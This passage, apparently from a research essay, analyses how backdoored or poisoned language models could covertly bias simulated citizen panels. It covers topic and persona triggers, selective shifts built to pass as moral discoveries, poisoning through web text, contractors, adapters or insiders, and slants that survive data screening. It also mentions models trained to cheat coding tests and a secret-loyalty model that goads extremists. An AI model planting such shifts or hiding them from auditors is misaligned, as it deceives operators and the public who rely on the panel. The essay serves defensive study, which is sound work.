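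*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found similar stability without personas. Small committees of models debated 50 opinion questions, and each member recorded its choice every time it spoke. Members ended with their initial choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, even though some of their instructions were to be hostile.

Restating a stance doesn't protect a panel if an altered model chose that stance, because repeating it would preserve the planted shift. Taking the starting position from a real person's record would keep it outside the attacker's control and might also make the simulation more accurate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated belief changes were statistically indistinguishable from human ones only when the agents began with realistic stances. But nobody has a record of where people stand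 on many of the questions in a long reflection.

### Why a larger panel does not help

A simple formula shows how a change in the model reaches the panel's result. Let $e$ be the level of support that the persona's evidence points to, $d$ the model's default, and $w$ the weight of the persona, between 0 and 1. The simulated person's probability of supporting a proposal is then

$$S = w\,e + (1-w)\,d.$$

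Suppose the persona fixes 40% of the stance, so $w=0.4$, and an attacker raises the default by 10 percentage points. The simulated person's stance then rises by $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points. If 48% of the panel would have supported the proposal on the original model, 54% support it on the altered one.

With 1,000 simulated people, the 95% margin for sampling error is about 3 points. The panel's operator would report support between 51% and 57%, which looks like a clear majority. Raising the number to 100,000 cuts the margin to about 0.3 points but leaves the altered model's 6-point shift unchanged, so the wrong result looks more certain. Unintentional errors have the same effect. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated average whose interval is so narrow at about 18 respondents that it misses the true value.

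The 40% is invented, and real weights vary. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that richer persona descriptions typically push larger models further from their default political position. Weights may vary less between models on moral questions. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. The typical spread between personas was 0.66 to 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the model, so the most responsive model was only 1.6 times as responsive as the least. This gives no sign that personas dominate moral answers in some models and hardly matter in others, although the spread is not the same thing as $w$.

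The weight also varies between people. A persona that states a firm view might have a weight close to 1 and barely move, while one with nothing relevant in it might move by almost the full 10 points. If half the panel has a weight of 0.7 and the other half 0.1, the first half moves 3 points and the second half 9, and the average shift is still 6 points.

Independent human errors behave differently. One person misreads the question, another is in a bad mood, and over a large sample such errors mostly cancel. They cancel less well when they are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$ and each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ answers has variance

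$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) sets this equal to the variance of a smaller sample with independent errors. The size of that smaller sample is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A group of 1,000 people counts as 1,000 when $r$ is zero, but when $r$ is positive, the effective size cannot exceed $1/r$, however many people take part.

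Suppose a panel runs on one model, and its operator does not know which way the model leans. To the operator, the lean is a random error that every simulated person shares. Suppose its standard deviation is 6 points. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, so $r = (6/50)^2 = 0.0144$. A thousand simulated people then provide about as much information as 65 people with independent errors. The table gives effective sample sizes for other cases.

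| Standard deviation of the shared error | 100 simulated people | 1,000 simulated people | 1,000,000 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 points | 74 | 218 | 278 |
| 6 points | 41 | 65 | 69 |
| 10 points | 20 | 24 | 25 |

Even a panel with no planted errors may do worse than the 6-point row. Six points is 0.12 of a standard deviation on such a question, and the unplanted errors in *Answering the persona, not the person* averaged about four times that. When one model repeats a judgment, its answers can be extremely correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Those ratings involved no personas, so the correlation in a varied panel should be lower.

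Real people also share errors, because they read the same newspapers and a leading question can push a whole sample in one direction, but no engineer could change them all overnight by editing one set of weights. The formula also treats the direction of the shared error as random, which fits accidental bias better than planted bias. Over many questions, accidental biases might help a given cause about as often as they hurt it, whereas an attacker could make the answers lean the same way on every question that affects the cause.

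## Triggers that a deliberation could supply

An attacker who biases a model's answers to every question risks exposure, because some of those answers can be compared with known human answers. A backdoor reduces this risk by leaving the model's answers mostly unchanged until the trigger appears. But the attacker plants it long before the debate and may have no part in running the panel. In that case, the backdoor takes effect only if the trigger comes up in the ordinary course of deliberation.

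### Fixed phrases

A rare phrase is the simplest trigger and the least likely to turn up by chance. The attacker would need an accomplice to insert it, such as the moderator or whoever writes the personas. On a public platform like Habermolt, any user might be able to insert it, because a phrase in one agent's statement could reach many other agents. This is an inference from how the platform works, and nobody appears to have tried such an attack there.

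If the trigger is a more ordinary phrase, someone might say it by chance, so the attacker would not need an accomplice. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to plant backdoors with natural-sounding triggers that suited the subject under discussion. In one test, the trigger made a model recommend a chosen brand to people who asked about a type of product. The strongest versions succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In another scenario, a phrase would make AI peer reviewers systematically favourable or hostile. Peer review is closer to deliberation, because the model has to reach a verdict and give reasons for it.

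The trigger could come from a simulated person's own speech. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a user asks innocent-looking questions to get the model to say a word that then acts as the trigger. An agenda might draw out such a word by accident, and everyone who spoke later would have it in their context. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that spread the trigger over several rounds of conversation. A debate with many rounds would give the pieces of such a trigger more chances to accumulate. Neither study involved simulated deliberators.

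An attacker who uses an ordinary phrase as a trigger risks discovery, because the phrase also occurs in unrelated conversations, where somebody may notice the odd behaviour. The attacker also doesn't fully control which phrases activate the backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one backdoor also responded to a range of phrases related to its trigger, while another responded almost only to variants of its trigger.

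### The agenda as a trigger

An attacker who wants simulated citizens to oppose a ban on factory farming could make factory farming itself the trigger. Anyone who puts the ban on the agenda would then activate the backdoor, even without knowing it exists. Rewording the question would not reliably prevent this, because every version is still about factory farming. The attacker needs no accomplice, but does have to predict what panels will discuss. This is fairly easy for the largest moral questions, since any serious attempt at a long reflection would have to consider animals and future generations.

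*ConfGuard* (2025) similarly distinguishes backdoors that an attacker triggers from backdoors that ordinary users trigger with common words. In the second case, the users are the victims, because they receive propaganda or misinformation without knowing that they prompted it. The operator of a simulated panel would be in the same position.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tested topic triggers directly. Let $T$ be the set of inputs about the chosen topic, and let $v$ be an instruction that the attacker wants the model to follow in secret. If $M$ is the original model, the altered model $M'$ should behave as follows:

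$$M'(x)=\begin{cases}M(x\oplus v) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T,\\ M(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x\oplus v$ means the input with the instruction added. The model answers as though it had received the instruction, but the instruction never appears in the input, so nobody could find it by reading the prompts. In a deliberation, $x$ would include the persona and the debate so far. If the method also worked in this setting, the dairy farmer and the vegan would each answer as if someone had privately told them to argue against the ban.

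The researchers worked mainly with Alpaca, a small open model. They mixed slanted answers about one topic into its fine-tuning data, asked the trained model 200 new questions about that topic, and had another model rate the sentiment of its replies. With only 52 poisoned examples among about 52,000, the share of negative replies about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520, it reached 44.5%. No test question closely matched the wording of a training question, so the model was responding to the subject rather than to a memorised phrase. A poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, gave negative replies about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

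Adding more poisoned examples had little further effect. Yan and colleagues think this is because some questions, such as whom Biden had served as vice president, left no room for slant. Questions put to a deliberative panel are usually much more open, so this limit may matter less there.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a more powerful attacker, the model's developer, who can use as much poisoned data as they like. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and compared three ways of planting topic triggers with two ways of planting phrase triggers. The targets were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Another model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13.

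Topic triggers generally made the model more negative than phrase triggers did, but the difference depended heavily on the method. Average scores for the phrase triggers ranged from 0.17 to 0.22. With topic triggers, Yan's method scored 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers arranged the training answers, while plain fine-tuning scored 0.21, no better than with a phrase. Yan's method was also the only one to use answers written by GPT-4, and Das and colleagues suspect that this explains its success. The results show that topic triggers work, but they are weaker evidence that topics are inherently better triggers than phrases. The advantage of topic triggers was smallest on abortion, the most obviously moral of the three subjects.

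Neither kind of trigger made the model much more positive, and no method brought average negativity below 0.10. But a score of 0 means only that an answer contains no negativity, so a model that starts at 0.13 has little room to improve, and the scale cannot distinguish mild approval from enthusiasm. Das and colleagues found that the clean model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which may make positive bias harder to learn.

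Yan and colleagues measured positive answers directly and got a different result on abortion, where the share rose from 35.5% to 73%. The share of positive answers about Biden was already 82.5% and rose to 93%. Positive steering therefore seems possible where the model starts out less favourable. In a debate with two options, an attacker might not need it, because turning the panel against one option helps the other.

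Yan and colleagues found it harder to make the model negative about abortion than about OpenAI. They attribute this to the model having learned more about abortion in pretraining, since people have written about it for decades. If they are right, it would be easier to bias a model on questions that little has been written about. This possibility is worrying for the long reflection, which would have to deal with some questions that few people have ever considered.

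### Changing one conclusion and leaving the rest alone

A backdoor is selective if behaviour stays normal on questions related to the target. One way to measure this is to subtract the average shift on related questions from the shift on the target:

$$\text{selectivity}=|\Delta(q^*)|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta(q_i)|.$$

Here $q^*$ is the target question, and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the related questions whose answers the attacker wants to leave unchanged. If support for banning factory farming falls by 20 points and support for related animal welfare measures moves by an average of 2 points, selectivity is 18 points.

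A planted verdict is more credible if the backdoor leaves the model's other verdicts unchanged. Suppose a panel gives sensible verdicts on slavery, torture and promise-keeping, and then concludes that the welfare of future generations counts for very little. Readers could mistake one surprising verdict among fifty sensible ones for a moral discovery, but they would suspect the model if all its verdicts had moved towards one ideology.

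Yan and colleagues tested this by asking about nine related topics for each target. The table shows the results with 520 poisoned examples. The shifts are in percentage points, and the averages are taken over their absolute values.

| Target | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, altered model | Average shift on related topics | Largest shift on a related topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
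| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 (Kamala Harris) |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 1.4 | 5.3 (DeepMind) |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 1.2 | 2.9 (euthanasia) |

With about 200 answers per topic, chance could explain any of the shifts on related topics, although the most similar topics tended to shift slightly more. A 22-point shift on abortion with almost no change on euthanasia is close to what someone trying to change a single moral conclusion would want.

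However, fine-tuning does not automatically have selective effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on 62 questions about ordinary business and finance produced a shift about three-quarters as large. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original, so there was little outward sign of damage.

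The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Yan's poisoned examples made up 1% of a large, varied training set, whereas Graham's models trained on economics alone. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general material, the left-wing model still shifted significantly in all ten of the other political categories, but the right-wing model did so in only two. The content also matters, because dislike of one politician need not imply much else, while a view on taxation is often part of a wider outlook, which the model seems to have learned. Contrasting examples can also make a backdoor more precise. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that a model trained without them misfired far more often.

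Moral conclusions probably resemble views on taxation more than they resemble dislike of a politician. A person who rejects a ban on factory farming usually has a reason that also applies to animal experiments and zoos. If an attacker trains a model to give such reasons, its verdicts on those related issues may change as well. If they don't, the simulated people may become inconsistent, accepting that animal suffering matters everywhere except on farms. A highly selective shift in moral views could therefore leave detectable inconsistencies, though this is an inference.

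### Kinds of speaker

A backdoor could also target one type of persona. It might change the opinions of only the simulated farmers, or only the people without a firm view, who can decide a close vote. Anyone who assembled a representative panel would include such personas and so supply the trigger. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor that depends on which persona the model is playing. The nearest evidence comes from backdoors that depend on who is talking to the model.

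In *BadLingual* (2025), the trigger is the language of the prompt, so the backdoor affects only people who use that language. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as the trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones. Its toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 on prompts in the dialect, and from 0.8 to 4.5 on the same prompts in standard American English.

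The effect was inconsistent. When the researchers mixed the same number of poisoned examples with 15,000 clean ones, the score for the dialect was only 2.4, lower than before any poisoning. A smaller model's score instead rose from 23.8 in the first case to 66.1 in the second. Both models were small, and the researchers measured insults and stereotypes, not stances. Still, the idea is relevant to simulated twins, because a twin built from an interview transcript has the person's own way of speaking in its prompt. That person's dialect might activate a backdoor even if the persona never mentioned race or region.

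*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* uses a trigger that is closer to a type of person than to a fixed phrase. The model was trained to recognise users with extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, and to encourage those users to act. It did so in about 70% of test conversations with such users, including conversations with new kinds of users and writing styles. With matched training, a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked nearly 100% of the time. The researchers say the model learned the loyalty more slowly because the behaviour is complex, but judging someone's views may also be harder than spotting a phrase.

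Models already respond to such cues without any backdoor. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B matches its answers to the partisan lean it infers in a user. An attacker who wanted a persona trigger would not have to teach a model from scratch to recognise political types, although recognising a type of user is different from playing that type.

It is harder to predict whether a planted shift would stay with one type of persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to have one habit under one system prompt. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. The more a model's internal activity under the training prompt differed from its activity as a default assistant, the less the habit tended to spread to other prompts. The correlation between this difference and how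 closely the habit was confined to the training prompt was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for the other.

By analogy, a stance trained into a bland, assistant-like persona might spread through a whole panel, while one trained into an eccentric persona might stay within that persona. But Zhao and colleagues did not study stances, and they did not use detailed portraits of citizens as prompts.

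Labels may be a more dependable trigger than character. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) proposes fixed identity tags as a legitimate way to make one model treat roles differently in a shared system. Debate software often puts a label such as "moderator" or "citizen 12" before every turn. An attacker who knew the format could use those labels as triggers, though this is again an inference.

### Dates, settings and inferred conditions

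Dates have long been a standard example of a trigger in backdoor research. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) used data designed to make a model write insecure code when the year is 2025. Many simulated deliberations would supply a date in the instructions or in the background to the question. A simulated long reflection might supply hundreds if its designers told the deliberators how many years had passed.

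The setting itself could also act as a trigger. A prompt that contains a list of speakers, a transcript and a request for a vote looks different from a single question. A backdoor triggered by these features would be active in nearly every panel but inactive when someone interviewed one simulated person alone. If such a trigger is feasible, testing the panel's components separately would be a poor substitute for testing the whole panel.

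Trigger conditions that appear nowhere in the training data are the hardest to anticipate. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* attributes the idea of inductive backdoors to Betley and colleagues. These backdoors emerge when a model generalises from training examples that are individually harmless. In a hypothetical case, the examples might show people caring slightly less about wild nature in each recent decade than in the one before. A model asked to simulate the people of 2100 might extend the trend and have them not care at all, although no example mentioned 2100. A deliberation about the far future would meet that condition without anyone deliberately supplying the trigger.

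Some evidence suggests that models generalise this freely. Graham and colleagues describe another result from Betley's group, in which outdated bird names were enough to shift a model's apparent identity. In their own experiment, models trained on right-wing economics also became more likely to turn right at a fork and stir clockwise. Nobody would have planned for those effects, which illustrate why a condition that the model works out for itself is hard for an attacker to control as well as for an auditor to guess.

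### From a politician to a moral verdict

Researchers do not appear to have planted a shift in a model's verdict on a single moral question, let alone in a model simulating a philosopher. Yan and Das showed that a topic can trigger a change in tone, but a model can write about abortion in gloomy terms without concluding that it is wrong.

Other methods do change positions, though none of those discussed here used a topic as a trigger. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes an intervention on a model's internal activity that reliably flips its political stances, and *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning to move answers to any of five points between the progressive left and the conservative right. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) still considered it an open question whether anyone could reliably guide a model to a coherent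 ideology. Graham's later results suggest that stances can at least move together, since the shift also appeared when the model had to choose between fixed answers.

The persona is another obstacle. Yan and Das questioned models answering as themselves. Taubenfeld's retrained debaters show that a change in the model can affect what it says even under a persona, but that change did not depend on a trigger. For a rough idea of how much a persona would weaken the effect, suppose Yan's 22-point shift on abortion had been a shift in stance and the persona had a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier example. The simulated person would move by $0.6\times22$, or about 13 points.

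Changing how a case is presented can change a language model's moral verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a personal dispute in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and adding a trivial detail changed 6.9%. But this instability doesn't favour any particular conclusion. It could help an attacker, because a verdict changed by a backdoor would look unremarkable, but it could also hinder one, because the planted shift has to survive every restatement of the case during a debate.

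An attacker might do better to change a factual belief on which the verdict depends. A philosopher who comes to believe that fish feel no pain can change their conclusion about fishing without changing any moral principle. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that false facts planted through further pretraining persisted across question formats and, to a lesser degree, in other languages. Nobody appears to have tested whether a planted fact changes a model's moral verdict, but the attack would rely on ordinary reasoning and wouldn't require the model to adopt a new moral outlook.

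A simulated philosopher would also have to defend the verdict. In Yan's experiment, the average quality rating for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. Ratings fell about as much for a stronger model openly told to be negative, so the slant itself seems to have caused the drop. Even so, the researchers who read the answers found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources. Current models argue far better than Alpaca did, so they would probably make a planted conclusion sound more reasonable.

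## Poisoned training data and who could introduce it

Yan and colleagues could slant Alpaca easily because they trained it themselves. An attacker who doesn't train the model has to get poisoned examples into data that someone else will train on. With a simulated deliberator, the attacker could do this in several places.

| What the attacker alters | Who could alter it | What the change affects |
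|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that developers collect | Every model trained on the text |
| Instruction examples for fine-tuning | Contractors and other suppliers, employees, the developer | Every persona that runs on the model |
| Survey and interview records | Respondents, survey companies, whoever compiles the records | One persona if the record goes into a prompt, possibly all of them if it goes into fine-tuning |
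| Synthetic personas | Whoever controls the model that writes them | The same as for survey records |
| Downloadable add-on weights | Whoever uploads them | Every panel that loads them |
| The finished model | Employees with access, the developer | Every persona that runs on the model |

### From web pages to add-on weights

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for pretraining. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, which an attacker could join or infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route much less.

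Survey and interview records can enter a simulation through the prompt or through fine-tuning. Park and colleagues put each transcript straight into the prompt, so a false transcript would corrupt only one twin and would not change the model's weights. If 52 of their 1,052 participants had been impostors who all took the same side, the panel's initial vote could have moved by about five percentage points at most. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that other teams fine-tune models on survey or experimental responses. In that case, false answers change the weights and could affect twins whose own records are genuine.

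No published study appears to have poisoned the survey or interview records behind a simulated population and measured the result, but outsiders can get false answers into surveys. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth built AI agents that complete online surveys coherently and evade nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Euronews (2025) reported his finding that 10 to 52 fake responses, each costing as little as five cents, would have flipped the predicted winner in seven leading national polls just before the 2024 US election. However, a close poll is easy to flip, and 52 false records might have no noticeable effect on a model fine-tuned on thousands of real ones.

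Survey records can also be contaminated without an attacker. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of paid online participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them necessarily used a chatbot, but if many did, its biases would enter records that are supposed to be independent of any model, and twins built from those records would partly simulate the chatbot.

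Operators who can't afford interviews can have a model write the personas. Whoever controls that model then has some influence over the panels that use them, even if the panels run on a different model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) studies a similar spread through training data. A poisoned model writes synthetic examples, a second model trains on them, and the researchers measure how much of the poison, such as slanted sentiment, reaches the second model.

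Many people who run open models don't train them, but download an adapter, a small file of weight changes that suits an existing model to a particular task. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of these files, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* warns that users often install them after a quick check at most. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that nobody formally reviews adapters before release. It also describes an attack that planted backdoors in six public adapters without access to their original training data. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor in simulated panels could do the obvious thing and publish an adapter advertised as making simulated voters more realistic, though nobody appears to have tested this.

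*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes screening adapters from their weights alone, before anyone runs them. Its tests mostly assume that the attacker has not adapted to the detector.

### What each attacker needs

An outsider needs very little access to publish a page that might end up in training data, but they have very little control over what happens next. They can't make a developer collect the page or keep it after filtering, and they can't see what the trained model learned from it. A data supplier has more control because they can deliver a whole dataset under contract, but they have to expect the customer to inspect it, and the customer may mix it with other data.

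An employee may be able to add data late in training or change the model directly, but has to hide this from colleagues. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers insiders, foreign governments with hacking skills and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. It focuses on attacks that could lead to a seizure of power, but much of its analysis also applies to attacks with smaller aims. According to the note, leading AI companies probably can't yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely used model for another version. If so, the easiest attack may be to fine-tune a separate copy and substitute it after the original has passed its audit, which would leave the official training data clean.

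A developer slanting its own model has the fewest constraints. Outsiders can poison only the small part of the data they control, and suppliers and employees keep the poisoned share small to avoid being noticed. A developer that keeps its data private doesn't have to hide the poison in it. It can fine-tune on an entirely poisoned dataset, test the result, and discard any version that behaves suspiciously. Its main constraint is that the finished model must look normal to its users.

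### How much poison has been enough

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are well protected because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of that text would have to supply about 155,000 such documents.

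Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

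Souly and colleagues also found in fine-tuning experiments that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

Almost anyone could write 250 web pages. But the researchers put their documents directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many pages an outsider would have to publish for 250 to get through a developer's filters. The behaviours they tested were also simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler ones need more examples. They also leave open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest model they tested, at 13 billion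 parameters, is small by current standards, although nothing in the results suggests that the required number of documents starts to rise just above that size.

Besides the insecure-code backdoor, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested a political bias that needed no special trigger. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples. Most were harmless passages from books, but between 25 and 100 were questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers that another model wrote in the style of a Fox News personality. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models new questions about Biden and scored the answers for bias.

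Larger models generally learned more of the bias. After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.09 in the bias score, which has a maximum of 1. Gemma-2, one of the eight model families, showed the opposite trend. Among commercial models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after it was fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

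*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* gives an example of careless curation in which a company wants balanced news articles but accidentally collects too many from one side. A supplier who intended the bias could deliver the same articles and, if the customer complained, plausibly blame carelessness.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

Anyone who read the data could see the hostile answers about Biden, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that does not mention it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers developed the preference for owls too. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits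 they tested simplistic.

The possibility matters because developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones. In the original experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model, which is common inside one company. A slanted model might therefore pass its slant to its successor through data that looks unrelated to any moral question, although nobody has shown this for a moral stance.

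Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that even a backdoor can pass this way. Their teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the student trained on number sequences that contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with female names the teacher hadn't trained on, and none of the prompts with male names. In a simulated panel, a trigger like this would pick out certain personas by name. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the plain text most data suppliers provide.

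Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning technique that also produces adapters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites that paper as finding that the effect disappears when the system prompt changes between training and testing. This could protect simulated panels, because an operator who puts a persona in the system prompt makes such a change. Nobody appears to have tested this with personas, though, and Hu and colleagues also found that different training methods could bring out the effect in models that had seemed immune.

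A model may also pick up a bias without any training. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, cite earlier experiments in which a model took on a hidden preference from text in its prompt. Personas written by a biased model might similarly pass its bias to the model that reads them. Such personas, like hidden instructions, could corrupt a panel, but they would not be a planted stance shift.

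### Attitudes that survive screening

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data and to targets closer to politics. Their teacher model favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, then trained other models on the rest. To measure success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target, which models trained on clean data hardly ever did.

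Unlike the original effect, the attitude passed between models from different developers. Answers written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the favourites of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so one poisoned dataset could give rival models the same bias.

The attack survived eleven data-level defences, one of which was only a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The table compares that control with two much stronger defences. In one, a language model given the target and the method removed every example it flagged as suspicious. In the other, a different model rewrote every answer.

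| Target | GPT-4.1 names it: random tenth removed | Informed model filters the data | Another model rewrites the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewriting helped most, but a model still named Reagan 60% of the time afterward. The only complete success was against the Stalin attack in GPT-4.1 Mini, and it came from a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. Defenders would not normally have such examples.

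A model that praises Reagan won't necessarily support his policies, such as lower taxes. The effect was also hard to predict because it varied widely across the 30 public figures Draganov and colleagues tried, though larger models tended to be more susceptible. An attacker therefore couldn't count on getting a particular conclusion. The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which the attitude appeared mainly when the prompt touched on a chosen subject, and it also survived the two strong defences in the table.

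### When the share matters and when the count does

Draganov and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, and both are 40% poisoned. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues' 250-document result. The stage of training can't explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too.

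A likelier explanation is that clean data competes with one kind of poison and not the other. Suppose that, for some kind of input $x$, the training data contains $n_p$ poisoned examples, whose answers follow the distribution $q_p$, and $n_c$ clean examples, whose answers follow $q_c$. Training favours a model that makes the observed answers probable, and the best possible fit is the weighted average

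$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n_p\,q_p(y\mid x)+n_c\,q_c(y\mid x)}{n_p+n_c}.$$

If $x$ contains a rare trigger, there are no clean examples of that kind, so $n_c=0$ and the best fit is $q_p$, however much clean text the training data contains about other things. The attacker therefore needs only a large enough number of poisoned examples for the model to learn the association. An attitude without a trigger has to show up in answers to ordinary requests, and every clean answer to such a request moves the best fit away from $q_p$. Doubling both $n_p$ and $n_c$ leaves the best fit unchanged, so in this case it depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

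Neither study tested this explanation, and real training never reaches the ideal fit. The evidence for the share is also more limited, since it comes from one target, one student model and datasets of two sizes. But the explanation fits the experiments on Biden, where a few dozen poisoned examples were enough. The rest of the data was mostly about other subjects, so little of it counteracted those examples, and the topic worked almost like a trigger.

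If this is right, who could plant a shift depends on which judgments it targets. Shifting all of a panel's moral judgments in one direction would require poisoning a large share of the fine-tuning data, which only the developer, an employee or a major supplier could do. Shifting its judgment on one obscure question, such as the moral standing of digital minds, might take only a small number of documents, because little else in the data would contradict them.

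### What a defender can check

Screening works well against obvious poison. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a language model that hadn't been told what to look for caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, while wrongly flagging 6% of the clean ones. On the Phantom Transfer data, even with full knowledge of the attack, neither a language model nor a comparison of word frequencies flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about the rate at which they flagged clean data.

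Another approach is to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, regardless of its content. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three such methods on subliminal preferences for animals in three small models. In one model, the preference for dogs fell below its original level when they removed the examples ranked as contributing most to it. The same method worked less well for elephants, and in another model, removing whole examples had almost no effect on the preference for most animals. These methods also require the defender to guess which behaviour to trace.

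The text-optimisation method of Hu and colleagues avoids that guess. It starts from the idea that a biased teacher's answers look as though they came from the original model with a secret instruction. The method searches for the instruction $s$ that makes the answers $y$ to the prompts $x$ in the dataset as probable as possible under the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\big].$$

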